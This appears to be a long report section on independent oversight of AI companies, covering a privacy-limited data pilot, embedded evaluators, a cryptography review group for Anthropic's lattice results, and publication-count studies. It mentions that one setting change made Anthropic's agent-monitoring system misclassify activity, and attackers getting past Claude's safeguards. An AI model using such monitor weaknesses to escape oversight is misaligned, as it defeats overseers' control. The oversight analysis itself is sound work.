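Because nobody is allowed to read the conversations, a badly worded question can produce false results that are hard to notice. Anthropic's own researchers address this by revising their questions over several weeks. The outside groups could not, because each new set of results would have needed another privacy review. They had to test their questions on WildChat instead, where conversations tend to be more casual and creative than Claude's, and some questions that had worked there produced misleading categories in the real study.

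Claude also gives an answer when there is no good one. In Anthropic's example, Claude is asked about each user's attitude to running and might infer that somebody who asks for book recommendations dislikes it, because reading involves sitting still. If researchers ask Claude to name a problem in every conversation, it will find one. The tool's instructions also favour clusters that describe harm clearly, so a correct answer without caveats may appear as "overconfidence". Anthropic therefore advises against using the clusters to measure how often a harm occurs.

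When Anthropic first tested the tool, about 3% of conversations did not clearly match the description of their cluster. The test covered only the topics of conversations, not judgements about a user's emotions or Claude's behaviour, which the Oxford group studied. The sample also excluded business customers on team and enterprise plans and those who build products on Claude, so the results cover only individual users.

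Anthropic gave a laboratory at Imperial College London two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits, with an offer of more, to try to identify users from the results. The laboratory identified nobody, but it linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. Anthropic now plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users in a cluster.

That change will make the tool even less suitable for security research, which often concerns rare events. If one conversation in 10,000 involves a certain type of attack, a sample of 250,000 would contain about 25, which may be too few to form a cluster. Anthropic would also withhold the description of any cluster that showed how attackers had got past Claude's safeguards. Each rule is reasonable, but together they exclude much of what a security professor would want to study.

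Anthropic found the pilot slow and expensive to run, and has not decided how far to expand it. Outside researchers can register their interest, but the company chooses whom to admit.

### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who has staff-like access to a company and can therefore examine systems that no summary would describe. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving these evaluators the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, including access to internal models, staff, agent logs and incident reports. Under the proposal, the company should also provide anything else the evaluators request unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it should explain to them.

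At a minimum, evaluators would examine how the company monitors its own AI agents, what it permits those agents to do, and whether its models behave as intended throughout their development. They would do this continuously because these systems change constantly. Until continuous review is feasible, companies should hold regular reviews and call evaluators back after serious incidents.

In the first such visit, in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its agents. METR found that changing a single setting caused the system to misclassify agents' activity, making monitoring much less likely. It considered this flaw very hard to spot without knowing Anthropic's infrastructure. The visit to OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in lasted only six days, and evaluators could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant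 infrastructure data.

To protect the company's secrets, evaluators might work on company-managed devices, sign confidentiality agreements and have their notes checked before they leave. They might also have to wait before taking a job with a competitor. Charnock and colleagues note that certain senior US bank examiners must wait a year before working for a bank they have supervised. Under strict rules, an evaluator could in some respects be less likely to take secrets to a competitor than an employee, who may be free to join one immediately.

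The evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every three months. The company would read it first and could redact sensitive information, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. The evaluators would keep control of the text and state whether any redaction affected their conclusions. These terms would restrict the company more than those of METR's study of research speed, under which Anthropic could remove any non-public information.

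Charnock and colleagues suggest that a contract could reassure companies worried about their reputation by letting them withdraw before the findings are published. A company that expected a bad report could then withdraw, and the public would not see the findings. If a contract includes such a clause, it should at least allow the evaluators to announce that the company has used it.

A senior employee responsible for safety would have to answer each report, and the company would publish which recommendations it intended to adopt. Evaluators could take serious or unresolved concerns to a body such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. This route may be the most useful part of the design, because OpenAI's committee now depends on the company's managers to brief it.

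Evaluators need funding because few organisations are qualified to do this work and each visit takes their staff away from other projects. Payment can be awkward, as it has long been for company auditors, because the firm they examine both pays them and can replace them. US national banks also pay for their supervision, through fees to a federal regulator, but they cannot dismiss an examiner whose findings they dislike. An AI company could similarly pay into a common fund that it does not control.

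Depending on a few organisations is a weakness. METR took part in the data pilot, reviewed Anthropic's risk reports and worked inside both companies. It has been willing to criticise its hosts, but it would lose a large part of its work if it lost access to one of them. More evaluators would reduce that pressure, and universities are an obvious place to find them. However, professors with classes to teach can hardly work continuously in a company's office, and doctoral students need results they can use in a thesis. Academics are more likely to join for a summer or a sabbatical, or to advise a nonprofit that does the daily work.

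Evaluators also need employees to speak to them freely. OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, who says the reason was how he communicated with METR. The dismissal gives staff a reason to be careful, so any contract should state what employees may tell the evaluators as well as what the evaluators may publish.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI have both promised to admit embedded evaluators. This is still voluntary, so a company can refuse and avoid the embarrassment that a more open competitor risks.

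### What Anthropic discovered about lattices

Outside review requires much less access, because the company sends its results to experts to judge. The most prominent recent example concerns ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two US standards meant to protect data from future quantum computers. In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, Ryan (2026) notes that most web browsers and servers already support ML-KEM and that Signal and iMessage use it.

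Both standards depend on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. One version is like solving a set of equations with small errors. Given that 3*a* + 5*b* is about 31 and 2*a* + *b* is about 9, a person can find whole numbers *a* and *b* by trial and error. With hundreds of unknowns, and arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock, no known method finds the answer in a practical amount of time.

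The numbers in these equations form a large table that users have to store and send. To save space, the designers of the standards gave it a pattern in which each row is a shifted copy of the one above, apart from some changes of sign. A 256-by-256 block then needs only 256 numbers instead of 65,536. Cryptographers call lattices with such patterns "structured", and the pattern might also help an attacker.

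Anthropic's unreleased models found a way to use it. Their attack needs a quantum computer, and its advantage appears only as the blocks become very large. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an old attack on blocks of size *n* takes 2^(*n*/4) steps and a new one takes *n*^(log₂ *n*):

| Block size *n* | Old attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^64 | 2^64 |
| 1,024 | 2^256 | 2^100 |
| 4,096 | 2^1,024 | 2^144 |

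The two are equal at first, but the new attack is far faster for large blocks. The real attack's running time has the same general form as the right-hand column, but with much worse constants. When there are several blocks, its exponent also grows with their number, *k*. The standards keep *n* at 256 and become stronger by adding blocks, which also slows the new attack. ML-KEM-512, for example, has two blocks and ML-KEM-1024 has four.

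The Cryptography Incident Review Group estimated that the attack would need far more than 2^1,000 quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, to break the smallest versions of both standards. The best earlier attacks need far fewer operations but are still impractical.

Experts differed more in emphasis than in substance. Before the papers came out, the quantum computing theorist Scott Aaronson wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* (2026) that the structured problems could no longer count as hard for quantum computers. Years earlier, he had asked the field why it did not accept larger keys in exchange for unstructured lattices. According to *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026), Anthropic said it was somewhat less confident in the two standards over the long run but still ranked them among the strongest available. Three of Anthropic's other papers strengthened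 the case for unstructured lattices.

### A review group with its own ties

The group that judged these results became public on 29 November 2026, the day after The Guardian reported rumours that AI companies were holding back important discoveries about encryption. Some people believed that a company had found a fast way to factor large numbers, which would expose much of the world's encrypted traffic. The group listed a "forthcoming" statement on its website without giving its subject, and Otto reported that the group had not said whether its work was related to AI. The statement appeared the next day.

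Several members had already received the papers, so the group probably formed around Anthropic's confidential briefing. Neither its site nor its statement names a founder or explains who chose the members. The group advises on how to disclose a break in cryptography, inform those affected and plan for replacements.

None of the 21 members listed on the Cryptography Incident Review Group's site gives Anthropic or OpenAI as an affiliation. Vadim Lyubashevsky works at IBM Research, Justin Thaler lists the investment firm a16z alongside Georgetown University, and Vinod Vaikuntanathan lists Duality Technologies alongside the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The group names these ties and notes that members serve in a personal capacity, but it publishes no rule about when a member should stand aside and does not say who receives grants or consulting fees from AI companies.

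Some members also have an intellectual stake. Lyubashevsky and Chris Peikert helped to invent one of the structured problems that Anthropic attacked, and Lyubashevsky helped to design both standards. They are among the people best able to judge the attack, but they would have preferred it to fail. The group still seems to have been critical of the standards. It wrote that the attack was likely to improve soon, and urged NIST to standardise more systems based on different mathematics, even if they were less efficient.

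Experts with no ties to AI companies are rare in this field. Ryan, who also found no practical threat, works at Trail of Bits, one of the first four companies to receive OpenAI's new credits.

### What one day of public review can show

Some members of the group had studied the papers for two weeks before it reached its verdict. They also used unnamed AI models to improve the attack and estimate how much computation it would need. That was enough time to answer the narrow question of whether the attack, as it stood, threatened the standards in use. The attack needs so much more computation than is practical that even a considerable error in the estimate would not change the answer.

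Judging whether anyone can turn the idea into a practical attack is much harder. Ryan expected a proper assessment to take weeks or months, and advised organisations to change nothing in the meantime because a hurried replacement could introduce its own mistakes. The group also left the question open. It advised continuing the move to the new standards, choosing the highest security level each application can support, and combining systems based on different mathematics.

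Part of the verdict also relied on Anthropic's word that it had found no better attack on unstructured lattices, which the group treated as meaningful evidence that these lattices are secure. The strength of that evidence depends on how much effort went into the search. A thousand failed attempts by a strong model would be reassuring in a way that three would not. This is presumably why the group wanted AI companies to report the effort they had spent on each system.

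Campus Technology's *Academic and Industry Researchers Join Forces to Advise on AI Security* (2026) describes the group as a possible model for independent oversight of discoveries made by AI. This model worked well for the lattice papers, but reviewers can assess only what a company decides to send them.

That limit became obvious five days after the group's statement, when Anthropic and OpenAI jointly disclosed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet today (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers and did not affect the new standards. The companies had told the US government promptly and did not consider the public to be in immediate danger. They made these discoveries "in recent months", so Anthropic almost certainly knew of its own when it published the lattice papers. The review group had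 not said that AI companies held no other discoveries, but its calm verdict may have given some readers that impression.

The companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They have a strong case for doing so, because nobody can repair the mathematics of a system already in use, and replacing it takes years. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems to the new standards only in the first half of 2027. But outsiders cannot judge how urgent the danger is, and the companies have given no date for releasing the details. In their joint statement, they mention close consultation with the government but no review of the findings by independent cryptographers.

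A confidential review by a few of the group's members would be a sensible compromise. They could publish their conclusions without the method, and readers would no longer depend entirely on the companies and the government. The main risk is a leak, as happened with the lattice briefing. According to Aaronson, Charles Hoskinson, one of the people Anthropic had briefed, posted a cryptographic hash of the main paper's title, a kind of fingerprint that would let him prove later that he had known it. Another user had AI models generate plausible titles until one matched the hash. Only the title leaked this way, and Aaronson thought Anthropic should have published the paper as soon as the rumours began, since it posed no immediate threat. A working attack on today's encryption would be far more dangerous to leak, but that is a better reason to limit a review to very few people than to refuse one.

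## What company laboratories publish compared with universities

The disputes at Google DeepMind and OpenAI concern a few papers and people. Some researchers have counted papers by topic to find out whether commercial interest shapes company research as a whole. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compares five companies with six US universities, using 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025.

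Strauss and colleagues took most of the papers from OpenAlex, a public research database, and added papers and research posts from the websites of Anthropic and OpenAI. To find those on safety and reliability, they searched titles and abstracts for 23 terms, such as "security", "bias" and "alignment", and found at least one in about half of the papers. They then used an OpenAI model to filter out most of these and sort each of the remaining 1,178 into one of eight categories. They do not report how often the model's results matched human readers' judgements.

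They also divided the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI gets credit for half the paper and half its citations. An author affiliated with both a university and a company counts for only one of them, so the data don't show dual appointments.

| Institution | Citations per paper | Papers on generative AI | Total citations, in thousands |
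|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 278 | 64 | 17.7 |
| Meta | 196 | 64 | 12.6 |
| Anthropic | 131 | 62 | 8.1 |
| Google DeepMind | 72 | 969 | 69.5 |
| Microsoft | 32 | 369 | 12.0 |
| University of Washington | 30 | 433 | 13.0 |
| Stanford | 24 | 828 | 19.7 |
| UC Berkeley | 23 | 421 | 9.7 |
| MIT | 20 | 607 | 12.3 |
| Carnegie Mellon | 19 | 878 | 17.0 |
| New York University | 17 | 411 | 7.1 |

The universities published more than twice as many papers as the companies, but the companies' papers received more citations in total. The companies also devoted a larger share of their papers to safety and reliability, about 17% compared with 12%, so any neglect of safety on their part must be limited to particular topics.

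### Which topics companies favour

Companies concentrate on alignment and on testing models, mostly before release. They study bias less than they used to, and Strauss and colleagues write that only academics now study it. The companies also published little on policy, the safety of AI agents or the social effects of products in use.

Strauss and colleagues then searched all the papers for words connected with eight areas of high risk in deployed products. They found that 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with any of these areas, and concluded that companies "severely neglect" them. Dividing their counts by each group's total gives a more mixed picture:

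| Area | University papers per 1,000 | Company papers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 14.8 | 5.9 |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 14.8 | 5.2 |
| Finance | 10.1 | 5.9 |
| Accuracy, including hallucinations and coding errors | 7.8 | 15.7 |
| Advertising and hiring | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 4.5 | 3.9 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Copyright | 0.8 | 1.3 |

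The whole gap between companies and universities comes from medicine, misinformation and finance. The two groups are about equal in four of the other areas, and companies published proportionally twice as much on accuracy. The numbers are small (the company figure for persuasion, flattery and addiction is based on six papers), so a few more papers could change several rows. Universities also published very little on most of these harms, and neither group had a paper on addiction to chatbots or the relationships people form with them.

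The search terms were also narrow. A paper counted as medical only if it mentioned hospitals, clinicians or health insurance, so the search could miss a paper about doctors and patients.

### Where security research appears

One of the eight categories is "privacy and security". It covers attacks on models, poisoned training data, stolen model weights and misuse, as well as methods for protecting personal data. Google DeepMind's work in this category stands out when Strauss and colleagues count papers instead of citations. They attribute this to Google's commercial interest in selling secure cloud services. That is plausible, but they also use commercial interest to explain why companies do not study bias, so the explanation is only useful if it also predicts which topics will be profitable.

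The category probably misses a good deal of security research, because each paper could have only one label. Perplexity's BrowseSafe, which came out after the study ended, could have gone into any of three categories because it is a benchmark, a defence against attackers and a tool for protecting agents. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) examines OpenAI's papers and web articles from 2015 to 2025 and finds a similar overlap in the web articles, where security merges with several other subjects into a general theme of AI safety.

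Much security work never becomes a paper. Project Zero's reports on software flaws, for example, would not count towards Google's total, however serious the flaws. Strauss and colleagues also excluded system cards, in which companies describe their tests of a new model, often including tests of its resistance to attack.

Company researchers also speak at industry events that academic databases tend to omit. *Who Shares What?* (2024) compares 9,728 abstracts from four academic and six industry security conferences, and finds that academics and practitioners share little information with each other. Both groups consistently covered the techniques that attackers use. The academic conferences and the hacker conferences DEF CON and Black Hat were less consistent in covering how organisations should govern security, respond to attacks and recover from them. Commercial conferences covered these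 subjects better. The study covers the whole security industry, not just AI companies, but nothing in it suggests that companies avoid discussing attacks.

### An earlier count at three companies

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), which predates the study by Strauss and colleagues, counted safety papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. It found 80 papers published between January 2022 and July 2024 on technical work to prevent large-scale accidents or misuse. Delaney and colleagues sorted the papers by hand and used a language model to check the result.

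| Subject | Papers |
|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 31 |
| Working out what happens inside a model | 19 |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | 9 |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 |
| Honesty | 3 |
| Safety by design, such as formal proofs | 2 |
| Removing dangerous knowledge | 2 |
| Deliberately misaligned models for study | 1 |
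| Interactions between several AI systems | 0 |
| Controlling a model that may be misaligned | 0 |

Robustness, the subject closest to security, accounts for an eighth of the papers. An error in the team's code left some relevant papers out of an earlier version of the study, and with so few papers in total, such a mistake can greatly affect the results.

Delaney and colleagues also asked what companies could gain from researching each subject, because some research stays private. They considered reputation, regulation and whether the work makes a product more useful. Training on human feedback began as a safety technique but also makes chatbots more helpful, which may be why it leads the table. The researchers saw little incentive for companies to do more work on safety by design, deliberately misaligned models or interactions between AI systems, and suggested that these subjects might progress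 slowly without outside funding.

Such a table goes out of date quickly. Its entry for controlling misaligned models is zero, but by 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI had systems that monitored their own AI agents for bad behaviour.

### More work and fewer papers

The number of papers a company publishes depends on how much research it does and what share of that research it publishes. Delaney and colleagues point out that this share probably varies by subject. Research on how models work internally is fairly harmless to publish, while some robustness research could teach attackers how to defeat a defence. Security is therefore one of the subjects where a paper count is most likely to understate the amount of research.

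Suppose a company has two research teams, one of which studies prompt injection. In 2024 each team completes ten projects and publishes eight papers. By 2026 the company is very worried about prompt injection, and the team studying it completes 30 projects. Twelve end as repairs to the product that nobody has time to write up. Publishing another nine would help attackers and publishing six would help competitors, so the company keeps those 15 private. It publishes papers on the other three.

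| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection projects | 10 | 30 |
| Prompt injection papers | 8 | 3 |
| Interpretability projects | 10 | 10 |
| Interpretability papers | 8 | 8 |

Prompt injection has grown from half of the company's research to three quarters, but its share of the company's published papers has fallen from half to about a quarter. Readers who only count papers may wrongly conclude that the company has lost interest in the subject.

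A topic can also be missing from a laboratory's publications for reasons other than secrecy. The researchers may consider it unimportant, lack the right expertise or leave it to another department. Strauss and colleagues name two causes, commercial incentives and the belief of many AI researchers that the greatest danger comes from the model itself. Researchers who believe this will study alignment before advertising, whatever their employer sells.

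Publication counts are also a poor guide to quality. In a count, a research post on Anthropic's website has the same weight as a peer-reviewed paper that took a year. Citations help a little, but they measure attention, and a few famous papers can dominate the total. Strauss and colleagues appear to have missed the roughly 13,000 citations of OpenAI's best-known paper on training models to follow instructions. Including them would have raised the company's total by almost three quarters.

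### Signs that companies are publishing less

Strauss and colleagues found that output fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, which was then tightening its review of papers. But it also fell at Microsoft and three of the universities. Research on generative AI was booming at the time, so some of the decline may come from gaps in the database.

Two studies of AI conferences support the idea that companies have partly retreated from publishing research. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch, Wahle and colleagues (2025) searched the acknowledgements of about 49,800 papers for company funding. The share of papers with such funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) follows five conferences up to 2024 and finds that the share of papers with at least one company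 author has declined notably since its peak between 2018 and 2021.

The second study also found that company papers had improved, relative to academic ones, in documenting their methods, code and data. It suggests this may be because companies now publish mainly work that no longer gives them a competitive advantage, which they can easily be open about. If so, a laboratory that withholds more of its research could look more rigorous to anyone judging it by its papers.

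Companies are posting more preprints, which are papers put online without waiting for peer review. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) reports that the number written only by company researchers grew by about 36% in 2025, although any precise figure is doubtful because many preprints lack usable information about where their authors work. Companies can publish more papers in total even while moving away from conferences.

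### Company money at universities

Comparing companies with universities assumes that the universities are independent of the companies. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) tested this by reading the websites and CVs of 267 computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. They looked for grants and awards from large technology companies, and then for any financial tie, including doctoral fellowships, internships and past jobs.

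| Professors | Direct funding: yes / no / unknown | Any financial tie: yes / no / unknown |
|---|---|---|
| All | 77 / 72 / 118 | 125 / 23 / 119 |
| Working on AI | 48 / 35 / 52 | 75 / 10 / 50 |
| With a paper on AI ethics | 19 / 14 / 16 | 32 / 1 / 16 |

The percentages usually quoted from this study cover only professors whose funding was known. Of these, 52% had received money directly and 84% had some tie. But 44% of all the professors studied had not published enough information to classify, so the true share with direct funding could be anywhere from 29% to 73%.

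Abdalla and Abdalla compare technology companies with the tobacco industry, which paid for research that drew attention away from the harm of smoking. They argue that company money can influence what academics study even if nobody intends it to, since researchers will propose what they expect a sponsor to like. Their figures measure how common company funding is but not how it affects research. They also give little support to the idea that companies single out potential critics, since among professors whose funding is known, 58% of those who had written on AI ethics had received direct funding, the same share as among AI professors in general.

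Even so, three of these four universities are also in the comparison by Strauss and colleagues, who grouped authors by employer and ignored their grants. If company money does steer professors away from some topics, the effect of commercial interest is larger than the measured difference between companies and universities.

*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) suggests that public records miss most of this money. Of the 295 papers it studied from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals, 49% had an author with a recent tie to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft that the journal's rules would require the author to disclose, but only 20% revealed a tie anywhere in the text. Of the 227 papers that declared no competing interests, 42% had one of these ties.

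The team also compared journal editors' CVs with public records of company funding. Only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor appeared in those records. If AI research is similar, the 9% to 11% that Gnewuch and colleagues found in acknowledgements is far too low.

### How many academics move to companies

Few computing professors leave for industry in a given year. The Computing Research Association surveys computing departments in the US and Canada annually. Its *Faculty Growth & Attrition* records 267 departures in 2025, of which 20 (7.5%) were to jobs outside academia. Another 105 professors and other staff retired, and 101 moved to a different university. In the same year, the departments hired 55 people from industry, mostly for posts without tenure.

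Companies recruit far more people at the start of their careers than universities do. Of the 1,515 US computing PhD graduates whose employment was known, 935 went into industry, CRA reports. Among departments that answered every year, industry's share fell from 63% in 2022 to 55% in 2024, then rose to 61%. A company can therefore hire security researchers before any university does.

The survey does not break these moves down by specialty, so it gives no figure for security. It probably also misses the arrangements most relevant here. Ninghui Li still has his post at Purdue, so the survey would count him, if at all, among the 11 people who switched to part-time work.

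A low average can also hide a field in which one company has hired most of the experts. The National Academies' *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (2025) names AI and security as the areas of greatest demand. It also cites a report by Amazon that the company had hired most of the specialists in automated reasoning, hundreds of people, over the previous decade. If this is accurate, there may be few experts left to check Amazon's proofs who have never worked for the company.

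### Avoidance or specialisation

Many academics think companies avoid subjects that might hurt them. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) attributes companies' emphasis on alignment and testing to "the familiar logic of the profit motive". A more charitable explanation is that companies specialise in what they are equipped to study. Research on aligning a frontier model is much easier with access to one, while a university may have a hospital, a law school and a sociology department that help it study other subjects.

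Both interpretations predict many company papers on alignment and few on medicine, so those results don't show which is correct. A better test is to look at subjects where a company has the best data but might not like the answer.

Companies devote a slightly smaller share of their published research than universities do to chatbot flattery, persuasion and addiction. If companies simply specialised in what they are best placed to study, their share should be much larger, because they hold users' conversations with chatbots. This suggests that they avoid the subject, although they might also hold back to protect users' privacy, or because their lawyers do not want a written study of a harm for which someone is suing them.

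Social media research shows a similar but less clear pattern. Bak-Coleman and colleagues divided their 295 papers into five topics. Papers with industry ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation, which puts the focus on users' choices. They were scarce in research on platform dynamics, even though the companies know the most about how their platforms work. However, much of that research concerns network structure and may attract mathematicians who don't need a company's help. The share of mental health papers with industry ties was about what one would expect by chance, though this is perhaps the most awkward subject for these companies.

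Research on accuracy is the best evidence that companies do not simply avoid embarrassing topics. Hallucinations embarrass AI companies and have led to legal trouble, yet they account for twice as large a share of company publications as of university publications. Customers will pay for a model that makes fewer mistakes, but are less likely to pay for one that flatters them less or that they use less often. Companies seem willing to publish about a flaw when fixing it makes the product more valuable, and much less willing when the harm comes from something that keeps people using it.

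Customers clearly want prompt injection fixed, so companies can be expected to publish plenty of research on it, as Perplexity has. They are least likely to publish narrower results, such as how often an attack succeeds against their current product or whether a competitor's product is safer. DeepMind allegedly held back papers of this kind. Counting papers by topic would not show that they are missing, because they belong in the same category as the security papers DeepMind did publish.
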